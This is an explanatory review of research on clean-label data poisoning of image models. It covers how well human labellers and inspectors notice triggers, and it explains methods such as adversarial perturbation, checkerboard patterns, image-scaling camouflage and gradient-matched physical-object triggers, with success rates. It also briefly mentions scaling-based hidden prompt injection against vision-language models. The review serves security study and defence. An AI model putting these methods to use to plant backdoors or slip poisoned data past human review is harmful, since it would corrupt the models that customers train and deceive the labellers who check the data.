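Many large image collections rely on people to check proposed labels. ImageNet's images came from web searches for the name of each class, so every image already had a proposed label. Mechanical Turk workers then saw the definition of one class above a grid of images and selected the images that contained that class, without knowing what the other classes were.

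*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) repeated this step on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, the study combined the existing label with the top guesses of ten models, giving about 14 possible labels, and had nine workers judge each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. They often accepted as many as ten classes for an image even when they saw only one object in it.

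The researchers then showed new workers a picture with a short list of the most plausible labels and asked them to name the main object. Workers picked far fewer labels when they saw the alternatives side by side, partly because the instructions allowed only one label per object, but a customer can impose the same limit. The main label that people chose matched ImageNet's for about 80% of the 10,000 images.

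These numbers don't mean that people would confirm any label they are shown. The alternatives were models' best guesses, so many were near misses, such as "assault rifle" for "rifle". A worker who would accept the wrong breed of terrier would be unlikely to accept a deer as a truck. For 150 of the images, no worker confirmed ImageNet's own label, which suggests that people reject obvious mistakes, although ImageNet's original workers had accepted those labels.

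The yes-or-no check therefore gives some power to whoever proposes the label. Someone who supplied both the images and the proposed labels might get honest labellers to confirm a false label if the true and proposed classes looked alike. Suppliers usually have to rely on labels that look correct, and this would loosen that limit. The study did not test this with deliberately false proposals.

### Explicit criteria and a practice round

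Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote unusually careful labelling guidelines for *ImageNet-D* because its images were so strange. They had used an image generator to put everyday objects in odd places, such as a bench in a swimming pool, or to give them odd textures and materials. They kept 4,835 images that several models got wrong and used Mechanical Turk to check the labels.

Workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each image: whether they could recognise the desired object, which might have a rare background, texture, material or style, and whether the thing in the picture could be used as that object. Before starting, they practised on two images and saw the correct answers. Each task then contained up to 20 images, including one that clearly belonged to the class, one that clearly didn't, and two that appeared twice. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed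 any of these checks. The 679 workers who passed submitted 1,540 tasks and reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of the images.

It's hard to know how much of that agreement came from the guidelines, because graduate students had already screened the images, careless workers had been removed, and there was no comparison group that skipped the practice round. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* also trained its labellers before their entry exam, but they still didn't agree on a label for 9% of its 104,450 images.

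Guidelines like these could help an attacker who has poisoned a batch. They prepare workers to accept strange surfaces and backgrounds, so workers may mistake a trigger for one of these. A customer could also use the same format against an attacker by putting a patched truck in the practice round and revealing the correct answer as "truck, looks altered". Zhang and colleagues had no reason to try this, and their form allowed only yes or no answers.

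### Predicting the label from the rules

Tsipras and colleagues reproduce a sample of their own guidelines, for a dog breed called the Lhasa apso. They told workers to select images showing the dog "regardless of occlusions, other objects, and clutter or text in the scene", and to accept only photographs. An outsider who has read those rules can predict what a labeller who follows them will do with an unusual picture.

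| Picture | Rule that applies | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a Lhasa apso wearing sunglasses | Ignore occlusions | Select |
| Photograph of a Lhasa apso beside a brightly coloured ball | Ignore other objects | Select |
| Photograph of a Lhasa apso with a line of text across one corner | Ignore text | Select |
| Painting of a Lhasa apso | Photographs only | Leave out |

The sunglasses, the ball and the text could each serve as a trigger, and under these rules none of them is a reason to reject the picture. An attacker who supplies images for a clean-label attack needs this predictability, because an image that labellers reject or can't agree on may never reach the training set. The customer could drop the rule about text, but would then lose many ordinary photographs with shop signs and captions.

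Outsiders often can't look up a job's labelling guidelines. Chang and colleagues couldn't get the instructions for three well-known image collections, and Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions in medical image analysis hadn't reported theirs. But every labeller on a job has to read its guidelines, so an attacker could get them by joining the job or asking someone who had.

The answers in the table follow from the wording of the rules, and no one has tested them with real triggers. Beck and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt them, because most of their workers missed errors they could have recognised only from the written rules. Labellers who skipped the Lhasa apso rules might accept a painting, but they would probably still select the dog in sunglasses, because it is obviously a dog.

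## Do labellers label triggered images correctly, and do they notice the trigger?

Ordinary labelling jobs ask people what a photograph shows, not whether somebody has tampered with it. If a photograph of a truck has patches in its corners, people can correctly label it a truck and still miss the tampering. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), an early paper on clean-label attacks, predicted that the poisoned pictures would go undetected even if people inspected them.

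Accurate labelling can help or harm the customer, depending on the attack. If labellers correctly label 95% of triggered pictures, a dirty-label attack loses nearly all of its poisoned examples, while a clean-label attack keeps nearly all of them.

### Mistakes on ordinary pictures

Measuring a trigger's effect on labelling requires knowing how often people mislabel images without one. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Mechanical Turk workers labelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. The researchers knew the correct labels but didn't use them to reject anyone's work. About 17% to 18% of individual labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote for each image reduced the error rate to 9%. The published figures imply that all three workers chose the same wrong label for about 0.5% of the images.

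Published datasets have fewer labelling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to find likely errors in ten well-known test sets. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each suspect item, or each item in a sample for the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the items that the software passed. By these figures, one worker's label for a CIFAR-10 picture is roughly thirty times as likely to be wrong as the published label. A customer who buys new labels should expect an error rate closer to the workers', at least for pictures as small as CIFAR-10's.

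Labellers' honest mistakes make a clean-label attack less effective, because the attacker needs the poisoned pictures to be labelled correctly. Suppose a malicious supplier includes 500 triggered pictures of deer in a batch, and the trigger doesn't affect how people label them. At the average error rates above, about 412 would be labelled "deer" with one worker per picture, and about 455 with a majority vote of three. The extra labels the customer pays for to improve quality would therefore also give the attacker about 43 more usable poisoned pictures.

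### Film reviews on Mechanical Turk

The obvious way to test whether triggers affect labelling is to hire workers through a platform, mix triggered images with clean ones, and compare the error rates. Few published studies seem to have done this with images. The closest in design, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), used short extracts from film reviews.

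The triggers were mostly styles of writing. An attacker might rewrite positive reviews in biblical English, so that a model trained on them learns to treat biblical English as a sign of a positive review. The attacker can then make the model classify a negative review as positive by writing it in the same style. The researchers compared three ways of rewriting the extracts: an existing program that fits text to a fixed sentence pattern, another that imitates a chosen style, and their own method, which uses GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

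The researchers first hired adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, accepting only workers with at least 99% approval and at least 10,000 approved tasks, which is an unusually strict filter. Each worker saw a mix of up to 30 clean and triggered extracts and was paid three cents to label each one "positive" or "negative". Seven workers labelled every extract. The researchers then gave the same task to five graduate students at their university, all native English speakers with no connection to the project, who each labelled 600 extracts. In both groups, a majority vote decided the final label. Half of the extracts were positive, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

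| Extracts | Platform workers: majority right | Students: majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 103 of 199 (52%) | 97 of 100 |
| Fixed sentence pattern | 102 of 197 (52%) | 80 of 100 |
| Biblical English, existing program | 98 of 200 (49%) | 78 of 100 |
| Tweets, existing program | 111 of 200 (56%) | 89 of 100 |
| Biblical English, GPT-3.5 | 122 of 200 (61%) | 98 of 100 |
| Tweets, GPT-3.5 | 115 of 198 (58%) | 100 of 100 |

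We can learn almost nothing about triggers from the platform workers' results, because the workers could hardly label the clean extracts correctly. Low pay doesn't explain this, since the students' $25 gift card came to only about four cents an extract. The workers probably weren't using a competent AI model either, because the classifier that the researchers trained on clean reviews got 93% right. Many of them may have clicked the same button repeatedly. At least six of the seven workers agreed on 69 of the 199 original extracts, compared with about 25 expected from random guessing. In 27 of those 69, they agreed on the wrong answer.

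The students' results are more informative. GPT-3.5's rewrites were at least as easy to label as the originals, even in biblical English. Many of the originals are fragments that could be read as praise or criticism, while GPT-3.5 tends to write whole sentences that make the opinion clear. For example, it turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance," which is much odder in style but clearly negative.

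The two existing programs often damaged the meaning. The program with the fixed sentence pattern turned the same extract into "if it's routine, it's not there", which hardly expresses an opinion. People who don't give such a text its intended label are reading it correctly, and the attacker loses that item. Careful labellers therefore filter out some poisoned items when adding the trigger also spoils the content.

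### Noticing odd text

A later study, *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), tested both labelling and detection with the same seven students, again native English speakers from outside the project. They first labelled 220 film-review texts as positive, negative or unclear. They then compared some rewritten texts with the originals, partly to learn what poison looks like. Finally, they saw 20 pages of 20 texts, half of them poisoned, and chose the ones that stood out.

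The study covered five existing attacks and five milder versions, each of which borrowed a single trait from one of the existing attacks, such as the slang of tweets without the hashtags. The table gives seven of the ten. The attack success rates are for models trained with poisoned data equal to 5% of the clean data.

| Trigger | Students agreed with the label | Poisoned texts missed | Attack success rate |
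|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "I watch this 3D movie" | 69% | 22% | 96% |
| Fixed sentence pattern | 18% | 38% | 81% |
| Biblical English | 87% | 36% | 99.6% |
| Style of a tweet | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| Internet slang only | 100% | 64% | 97% |
| Short, choppy sentences only | 100% | 64% | 99.8% |
| Rewriting in no particular style | 100% | 94% | 11% |

The students labelled every sampled tweet-style text as the attacker would want, but when asked to look for oddities, they picked out such texts 46% of the time.

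Making a trigger harder to spot can also weaken it. Plain rewrites, which the students passed 94% of the time, made a very poor backdoor. But the single-trait triggers kept nearly all of their effect while students missed almost two-thirds of them, so an attacker doesn't have to give up much effectiveness. Each row is based on about 20 texts per task and the same seven people, so differences of ten points could be chance.

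The fixed sentence pattern did far worse here than in the earlier study, where students agreed with the intended label for 80% of the texts. This is probably because You and Lowd chose the poisoned texts that a clean model was most likely to misclassify, which strengthens an attack but also favours texts whose labels are wrong. Honest people labelling those texts from scratch would have given most of them a different label than the attacker intended.

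Both text studies used easily recognised styles. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a small test of a less obvious trigger. Six doctoral students in machine learning, who had read the paper and knew the dataset, searched 100 film-review texts for poisoned ones. They had unlimited time and didn't know whether there were any. Two of the six found the only poisoned text, "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict." The researchers draw no conclusions from so small a test, and note that one poisoned text in a hundred is an unrealistically high share.

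### Inspectors from three labelling companies

For images, the largest test of professional data labellers is in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which also proposes an automatic way to find clean data. The researchers recruited 48 experts from three labelling companies and made 16 poisoned sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, one for each of 16 attacks. They put poisoned pictures in the same 100 positions in every set so that the sets would be comparable. A different three experts inspected each set.

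Experts saw pictures with their labels and judged whether each picture was clean and consistent with its label. On average, they wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. How well they detected poisoned pictures depended almost entirely on whether the label was false.

| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned pictures missed | Poison left among the pictures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
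| Label only | 1 | 8.33% | About 1.0% |
| Picture and label | 10 | 10.8% | About 1.3% |
| Picture only | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. A set starts with 900 clean and 100 poisoned pictures, and the experts pass about 818 of the clean ones. If they also pass 86 poisoned ones, inspecting all 1,000 pictures lowers the poisoned share only from 10% to 9.5%, and the customer loses about 82 clean pictures.

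Zeng and colleagues compare the experts' 86% miss rate with the 90% that someone would miss by flagging a tenth of the pictures at random. The experts' false-alarm rate is a slightly better baseline. They flagged about 9% of the clean pictures and under 14% of those with hidden changes, a gap of less than five percentage points.

The ten attacks that changed both picture and label included some conspicuous triggers, such as patches and watermarks. The experts caught slightly fewer of these pictures than of those with only a false label, though they should have caught more if they had been spotting the triggers. The difference of 2.5 points means little because only three people inspected the label-only set, but nothing here suggests that the triggers helped the experts. They were probably noticing that a picture labelled "deer" showed a truck, which an ordinary labeller would also notice.

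The experiment also gives indirect evidence about labelling. To pass a picture, an expert had to both accept its label and consider it clean. The experts accepted the correct label on over 86% of pictures with hidden changes and about 91% of clean ones. That small gap includes both the cases where the change made a picture harder to recognise and those where an expert noticed the tampering, so the changes can't have made the pictures much harder to recognise. Choosing a label from ten is harder than accepting one, so the result doesn't give an error rate for an ordinary labelling job.

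Three of the five attacks that changed only the picture were versions of one method, Narcissus. Its standard version shifts each pixel's brightness by at most 16 steps out of 255. The 86% therefore mostly reflects faint changes, and is not a good guide to how often people would miss a bright patch on a correctly labelled truck. None of the 16 sets tested that case on its own, because the study's standard patch attack also used false labels.

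### Obvious triggers and faint ones

*WaNet* (2021) comes closer to testing only whether people notice the trigger. It introduces a trigger that slightly stretches and warps a picture. To compare this with four earlier triggers, the researchers took 25 pictures of traffic signs and made a triggered copy of each. They explained how the attack worked to 40 people, who then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. The participants did not have to judge labels.

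| Trigger | Triggered signs caught | Clean signs wrongly flagged | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 85 |
| Second image blended in | 98.6% | 10.1% | 89 |
| Wave pattern over the picture | 97.3% | 2.6% | 95 |
| Fake reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 85 |
| Warping | 61.4% | 17.4% | 44 |

Someone who guessed would flag triggered and clean signs equally often and score zero in the last column. Trained viewers who know what to look for can therefore easily see most older triggers. The labelling companies' experts scored less than 5 on the same measure when only the picture had changed.

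Participants caught 61% of the warped signs and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean ones. This is well above guessing, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that people can't detect warped pictures. Traffic signs may also be an unusually hard place to hide warping, because people know that a round sign should be round. The two warped signs that participants caught most often had a circle slightly out of shape and an edge that curved. The same distortion would probably be harder to see on a deer.

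Newer triggers can be even harder to notice. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on customers who enlarge a small dataset with an image generator. The attacker alters the picture partway through generation, and the later steps smooth over the change. Twenty people were told the typical features of backdoor triggers, then asked to pick the one poisoned picture from each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

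The researchers used 200 groups from each of three datasets. If all 20 participants made all 600 choices, even a small ability to see the trigger should have shown up. Error rates were 80.43% and 79.45% on the two datasets with larger and sharper pictures than CIFAR-10. Despite being this hard to see, the trigger could still work, with an attack success rate of 98% on the CIFAR-10 pictures and 72% on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, but only 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car. Participants had learned about triggers in general, though, and might have done better after seeing examples of this one.

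In *Megatron* (2024), volunteers saw a poisoned picture beside the clean original, a comparison that no labeller gets. They rated how alike the two pictures looked, and more than half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9 out of 5. They also had to say which of the two was malicious. For about half of the poisoned pictures, fewer than 48% of their answers were right, when guessing would give 50%. The other half may include some that people could recognise fairly well, so the result shows only that an attacker can find some pictures that pass unnoticed.

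### What an ordinary labeller would notice

The people in these tests knew they were looking for tampering, and most had some training, unlike labellers on an ordinary job. When they miss a trigger, that is strong evidence that ordinary labellers would miss it too, but when they catch one, that is much weaker evidence that ordinary labellers would notice it. If 40 briefed people catch 91% of patched traffic signs, the patch is visible, but a labeller deciding between "truck" and "deer" may look at the truck and never check the corners of the image.

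Ordinary labellers also work quickly. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers each sorted 200 CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten classes. Each worker took about 15 minutes, or 4.5 seconds a picture, and earned $1.50. The researchers showed an obvious picture at regular intervals as an attention check, and discarded the answers of only 14 workers for failing too many checks.

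Picture size also matters, and a larger picture could make a trigger easier or harder to notice. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a faint change is easily lost among the blocky details, but a patch of a few pixels takes up a noticeable part of the scene. A faint pattern that people miss at that size might show up in a larger picture on a smooth area such as a clear sky. The generator attack suggests that larger pictures don't always make triggers easier to spot, but it is only one attack and was designed to be invisible. Zeng and colleagues caution that they tested only CIFAR-10 and that resolution might change the result.

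Poisoned pictures made up half of the traffic-sign test, a fifth of the generator test and a tenth of the labelling-company test. Real attacks may need far fewer. Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label attack that works when 0.05% of the training set is poisoned. The rarer the poisoned pictures, the larger the share of false alarms among those a customer's inspectors flag. Suppose 500 pictures in a batch of 50,000 carry a trigger, and inspectors perform as people did in the tests.

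| Trigger | Poisoned pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Share of flagged pictures that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, trained viewers | About 457 | About 3,020 | 13% |
| Warping, trained viewers | About 307 | About 8,610 | 3.4% |
| Faint changes, labelling-company experts | Under 70 | About 4,520 | Under 1.6% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because people who rarely see poison would probably flag fewer pictures of either kind. For faint changes, the proportion of poison among flagged pictures would be hardly higher than the 1% in the whole batch, so rechecking them would be little better than rechecking random pictures. For patches, rechecking would be worthwhile even though seven out of eight flagged pictures were clean, because the reviewer would find several hundred pictures with the same patch in the same place and could then search the rest of the batch for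 it.

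## How can an attack succeed when every labeller is honest?

A clean-label attack requires only a supplier who alters some photographs before upload, so it can succeed even when every labeller is honest. In some published attacks, the model receives the same picture the labeller sees plus a pattern, while in others it receives an entirely different picture.

### Why a stamped trigger usually fails

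The simplest version of the attack is to stamp a pattern on photographs of deer and change nothing else. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-white pattern in one corner. Even when 1,250 pictures, a quarter of a class, were stamped, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. About 75 stamped pictures were enough when they also carried false labels.

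Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a wrong or low-confidence answer. Pictures that the model already classifies well have a low loss and cause little adjustment. A picture of a deer stamped with the attacker's pattern still looks like a deer, and a model that has seen thousands of ordinary deer can classify it without using the pattern. If a stamped picture shows a truck but is labelled "deer", only the pattern accounts for the label, so the model learns the pattern.

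### Making the deer harder to recognise

The researchers solved this problem in 2019 by making each deer difficult for a model to classify but still recognisable to people, and only then adding the trigger. They made the images difficult in two ways.

One method used a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. The researchers found one list that reproduced a picture from the target class and another that reproduced a picture from a different class. They then generated a new picture from the list a fifth of the way from the first to the second.

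The other used adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes calculated to make a model fail. The attacker trains a separate model with parameters *θ*, takes a picture *x* with correct label *y*, and searches for

*x*′ = the picture within distance *ε* of *x* that has the highest loss *L*(*x*′, *y*, *θ*).

The researchers set *ε* to 300, measuring distance as the square root of the summed squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so this is equivalent to shifting each one by about 5 steps out of 255. They looked at a sample and judged that every picture still matched its label, but they didn't test this on labellers.

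With perturbations, 75 poisoned pictures gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The trigger was fully visible, and the model was trained without data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped and flipped copies. Augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but when the trigger was repeated in all four corners, the attack worked better with augmentation than without it. A fainter four-corner trigger needed about 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. The attacker could still show the finished model the full-strength trigger, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had achieved more than 20%.

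The researchers also checked whether the model relied on the trigger as intended. During training, its loss on the poisoned pictures was low, but when they removed the trigger from the same pictures, the loss was high. The model had learned the trigger rather than how to recognise those particular pictures.

Making a picture harder to classify doesn't always help the attacker. A little random noise strengthened the attack, but heavy noise weakened it. The researchers suggest that when almost nothing of the animal is left, the model needs only a weak association with the trigger to classify the picture in training, and the features of a clear picture later override that association. Perturbed pictures still contain strong features, including some from wrong classes, so the model has to learn an association strong enough to outweigh them.

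### A pattern that works without hard pictures

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a clean-label attack can succeed with the right fixed pattern, without using another model to tailor the pictures or the pattern. Such tailoring had seemed necessary for years. The pattern makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and slightly darker across the whole picture, by at most 10 steps out of 255.

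They derived the pattern from the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. A useful trigger should stand out from this natural variation, so they looked for the pattern *g*, with values between −1 and 1, that maximises the sum of (*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)² over neighbouring pixels, plus a smaller term that rewards large values. The sum is largest when every pixel has the opposite sign to its neighbours, forming a checkerboard. The calculation uses no training pictures or model.

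On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned pictures gave an attack success rate of 95.7%, and a single one gave 74.4%. The label-consistent attack reached 0.57% with 20 pictures under the same limit on pixel changes, and none of six other attacks under that limit exceeded 10.2%. Some of the older attacks were designed for much looser conditions, so the comparison doesn't overturn their original results.

The checkerboard doesn't work this well on every dataset and network. On 100 ImageNet classes, the attack needed 520 poisoned pictures, 40% of the target class, to reach 83.8%, and 460 pictures gave only 59.2%. Against ViT-Small, a different network design, 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures gave 35.8%.

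Resizing can also be a problem for someone who supplies ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues list their pictures at the size the model uses, but customers often shrink larger ones. If the software averages each block of 16 by 16 pixels, the lighter and darker pixels cancel out and the pattern disappears. The supplier would probably need to know the customer's input size and make the squares larger to suit it.

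### The labeller and the model see different pictures

Shrinking an image can also help an attacker. A labeller usually sees the photograph at roughly its original size, while the model receives a reduced copy that nobody inspects. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) traces the vulnerability to resizing methods that ignore most pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps some pixels and discards the rest, as *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates.

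Suppose the software shrinks a photograph from 1,024 to 64 pixels a side by keeping one pixel from every 16 × 16 block. The reduced picture contains only 4,096 of the original 1,048,576 pixels. An attacker who changes those pixels, about 0.4% of the photograph, controls the whole image the model receives. The labeller still sees a deer in the full-size photograph because the other 99.6% of its pixels are unchanged.

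The attacker calculates the smallest change Δ to the large picture *S* that makes scale(*S* + Δ) almost identical to a chosen small picture *T*. The changed pixels look like sparse noise and are easier to hide when the reduction is large. At a factor of 4 the attacker has to control about 6% of the pixels, and at a factor of 2 a quarter of them.

Other resizing methods blend several pixels, but this doesn't always prevent the attack. Quiring and colleagues note that two widely used libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, in effect used nearest-neighbour scaling whenever the reduction factor was an odd whole number. Area scaling, which averages every pixel in the block, removes the vulnerability.

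Image-scaling camouflage can make an honest label false. The attacker hides a picture of a truck, with patches in the corners, inside a photograph of a deer. The labeller sees a deer and clicks "deer". Scaling the image down for training reveals the truck, so the model trains on a patched truck labelled "deer", as in a dirty-label attack.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, were the first to study camouflage and poisoning together. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 pixels a side and hid in them a black square that appeared only when the pictures were scaled down to the model's input size of 32 pixels a side. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked almost perfectly, and hiding the square did not make it less effective. That experiment still relied on false labels. In another, they hid a faint copy of a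 dog in correctly labelled pictures of cats, so that the model would later classify that particular dog as a cat.

### One photograph for several input sizes

Camouflage made for one input size normally fails at another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) got round this in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* by hiding several small pictures in one large one. Shrinking the large picture to a different size reveals a different hidden picture. They searched for a change that kept the large picture close to the original while bringing every reduced version close to its target.

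The main test was face recognition, with 4,921 training pictures of 60 people. The researchers made 59 poisoned pictures that appeared to show one target person but contained hidden images of other people, each with a blue square in the corner. The model learned to identify anyone with the square as the target. The attack success rate was 100% at each of three input sizes, 96, 112 and 224 pixels a side. At 224 pixels, the model's accuracy on clean pictures was 95.8%, compared with 95.7% for a model trained on clean data. With 30 poisoned pictures, the attack success rate was still 95.4%.

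Thirty pictures are 0.6% of the training set, but the dataset contained just 90 pictures of the target person. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large share of that person's pictures, which is easier for someone poisoning their own pictures than for an outsider.

Hiding more pictures also damages the visible one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, faces 448 pixels wide scored 0.74 with one hidden picture and 0.47 with three. Labellers could probably still recognise the person, but they might notice that something was wrong with the photograph. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity by computer and didn't test the pictures on people. The camouflage worked only when the customer used the same resizing method as the attacker. When the researchers made a picture for nearest-neighbour scaling and shrank it by another method, the model received the innocent picture.

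### A person the detector learns to ignore

Some customers ask labellers to draw boxes around objects instead of giving each photograph one label. *TransCAB* (2022), also called MACAB, is an attack on detectors, the models that learn from such boxes to find people, bicycles and other objects. Its trigger is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it.

The researchers photographed a scene with someone in the T-shirt, then removed that person with editing software. They enlarged the edited scene and hid the original inside it. Anyone looking at the large picture sees, say, a bicycle and one person, and draws two correct boxes. When the picture is reduced, the person in the T-shirt reappears without a box, so the detector learns to treat people in that T-shirt as background. In the experiments, the attacker supplied both the pictures and the boxes, but the boxes were correct, so an honest labeller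 should draw much the same ones.

The rest of the scene had to stay the same. When the researchers used unrelated photographs as cover, the boxes no longer matched the images the detector received, and it missed other people and even bicycles whenever the T-shirt was in view.

YOLOv4, a common detector, missed the person in the T-shirt more than 80% of the time on average across 16 test videos when 20 of its 14,041 training pictures were poisoned. The attack succeeded 94% of the time with one random set of 20 pictures and 59% with another, which had more people with their backs to the camera, hiding the bear. Three sets chosen for front views and varied scenes averaged between 90% and 94%, although one set's results ranged from 52% to 100% across individual videos.

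The attack also worked on YOLOv3, a detector closely related to YOLOv4, with a success rate of 86%. The number of poisoned pictures that gave a 95% success rate on YOLOv4 gave only 36% on CenterNet, which has a different design. Raising the poisoned share to 0.5% increased the success rate on CenterNet to 98%. A variant that made detectors mistake the person for a dining table was harder and never reached 80% on CenterNet.

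Researchers are still finding new ways to exploit the difference between full-size and reduced pictures. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) hid instructions that appeared only after scaling, and the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) studies pictures whose hidden content becomes readable when they shrink from 512 to 64 pixels a side. Both papers study attacks on finished models, not training data, but these attacks rely on the same difference between what people and models see.

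### An ordinary object as the trigger

Wearing sunglasses is easier than adding a faint pattern to the image from someone else's camera. But if the attacker supplies correctly labelled pictures of the target person in sunglasses, the attack has the same problem as the stamped deer. Dao, Doan and Wong planted the backdoor without putting the object in any training picture (*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, 2026).

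Suppose the attacker wants cats beside a tennis ball to be classified as koalas. The attacker alters a few correctly labelled koala pictures, changing each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that training on them has the same effect as training on cats with tennis balls labelled "koala". In the most successful version, the attacker compares gradients, which are the directions in which a batch of pictures pushes the model's parameters during training. If *g*₁ is the gradient from the altered koalas and *g*₂ the gradient from the falsely labelled cats, the attacker adjusts the koalas to minimise

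1 − (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖).

This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the altered pictures then teaches the model about a tennis ball that no labeller could have seen.

The researchers tested the attack on face recognition and animal classification, using networks pretrained on a large image collection and retraining all of their parameters. The table compares the attack with two alternatives. One adds real photographs of the object with false labels to the training set, and the other is the label-consistent attack with a digital picture of the object as its trigger.

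| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Altered pictures, correct labels | Real object, false labels | Label-consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 30 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Fake beard | 26 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | 75.3% | 73.0% | 0.9% |
| Phone | 30 | 61.5% | 56.4% | 0.0% |

The new attack worked about as well as one that uses false labels. Its small lead for the tennis ball is within the variation between the three runs. The label-consistent attack failed because it trains the model to recognise a fixed pattern, while a real object changes in size, angle and lighting.

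The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured success on all their photographs of the object, including the half they used to create the poison. The attack also targets only one person or class, so it doesn't let just anyone in sunglasses pass as the target.

Its main weakness is that the attacker has to know the type of network. Poison made with one design and used on another succeeded only 0–2.4% of the time. Poison made with four designs at once succeeded 87–94% of the time on three of them and 37% on the fourth. An attacker can therefore cover several likely designs, but the test included no networks outside those four, so it doesn't show what happens if the customer uses a different one.

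*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows that an attack's success depends heavily on the object and the people involved. With changes limited to 8 steps per pixel, a sticker on the face never worked for one pair of people but worked 65% of the time for another. Earrings worked 11% and 2% of the time, respectively. In another test, the fake-beard backdoor worked 98.7% of the time, but similar-looking objects also triggered it about half the time, and other people wearing the beard triggered it 12.5% of the time. Changing the attack to reduce these accidental triggers cut the rate for other people to 3.9% but hardly affected the rate for similar-looking objects. Accidental triggers could expose a backdoor by causing the model to misidentify an ordinary user.

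### Pictures that mislead people

An attacker could also alter a picture so that an honest labeller sees the wrong thing. If people labelled a patched truck "deer", the attacker would have a dirty-label attack without a dishonest labeller. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* suggests this may be possible. The researchers calculated perturbations with a model trained to resist such changes, and at high strength the pictures began to look like another class. They kept the strength low to avoid this.

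Experiments have found that much smaller changes can influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues flashed pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that perturbations designed to fool models also swayed people's answers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time pressure. They showed people two versions of a picture that didn't contain a cat, for instance, and asked which looked more like one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

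Slightly preferring one of two pictures of a vase is very different from labelling a vase "cat". Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo came closer to showing that kind of error in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). Perturbations calculated with ordinary models hardly affected which object people reported, but those calculated with models trained to resist perturbations strongly affected people's answers and could steer them towards a chosen class. None of these perception studies trained a model on the resulting labels. For a false label to survive a majority vote, the picture would also have to mislead most of the people who saw it.

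### What the attacker needs

All these attacks depend on getting altered pictures into the customer's collection. *TransCAB* lists several routes, including volunteer contributions, pictures left on the web for a customer to copy, and an insider. A regular supplier could supply enough altered pictures, since 1% of a batch of 50,000 photographs is 500, more than most of the attacks above used. Someone who leaves pictures on the web has much less control, because the customer may collect only a few of them or none.

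The attacks differ more in what else they require.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Other requirements | Showing the trigger later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Works best with the same type of network; weaker with a different one | Similar pictures for training a separate model | Add a pattern to the picture |
| Checkerboard | None, if the pictures are already the right size | Pictures of the target class | Add a pattern to the picture |
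| Image-scaling camouflage | Input size and resizing method | Pictures larger than the input size | Use a patch or a real object |
| Ordinary object | Type of network, or a set of candidates that includes it | The customer's training pictures, and photographs of the object with the chosen person or class | Wear or hold the object |

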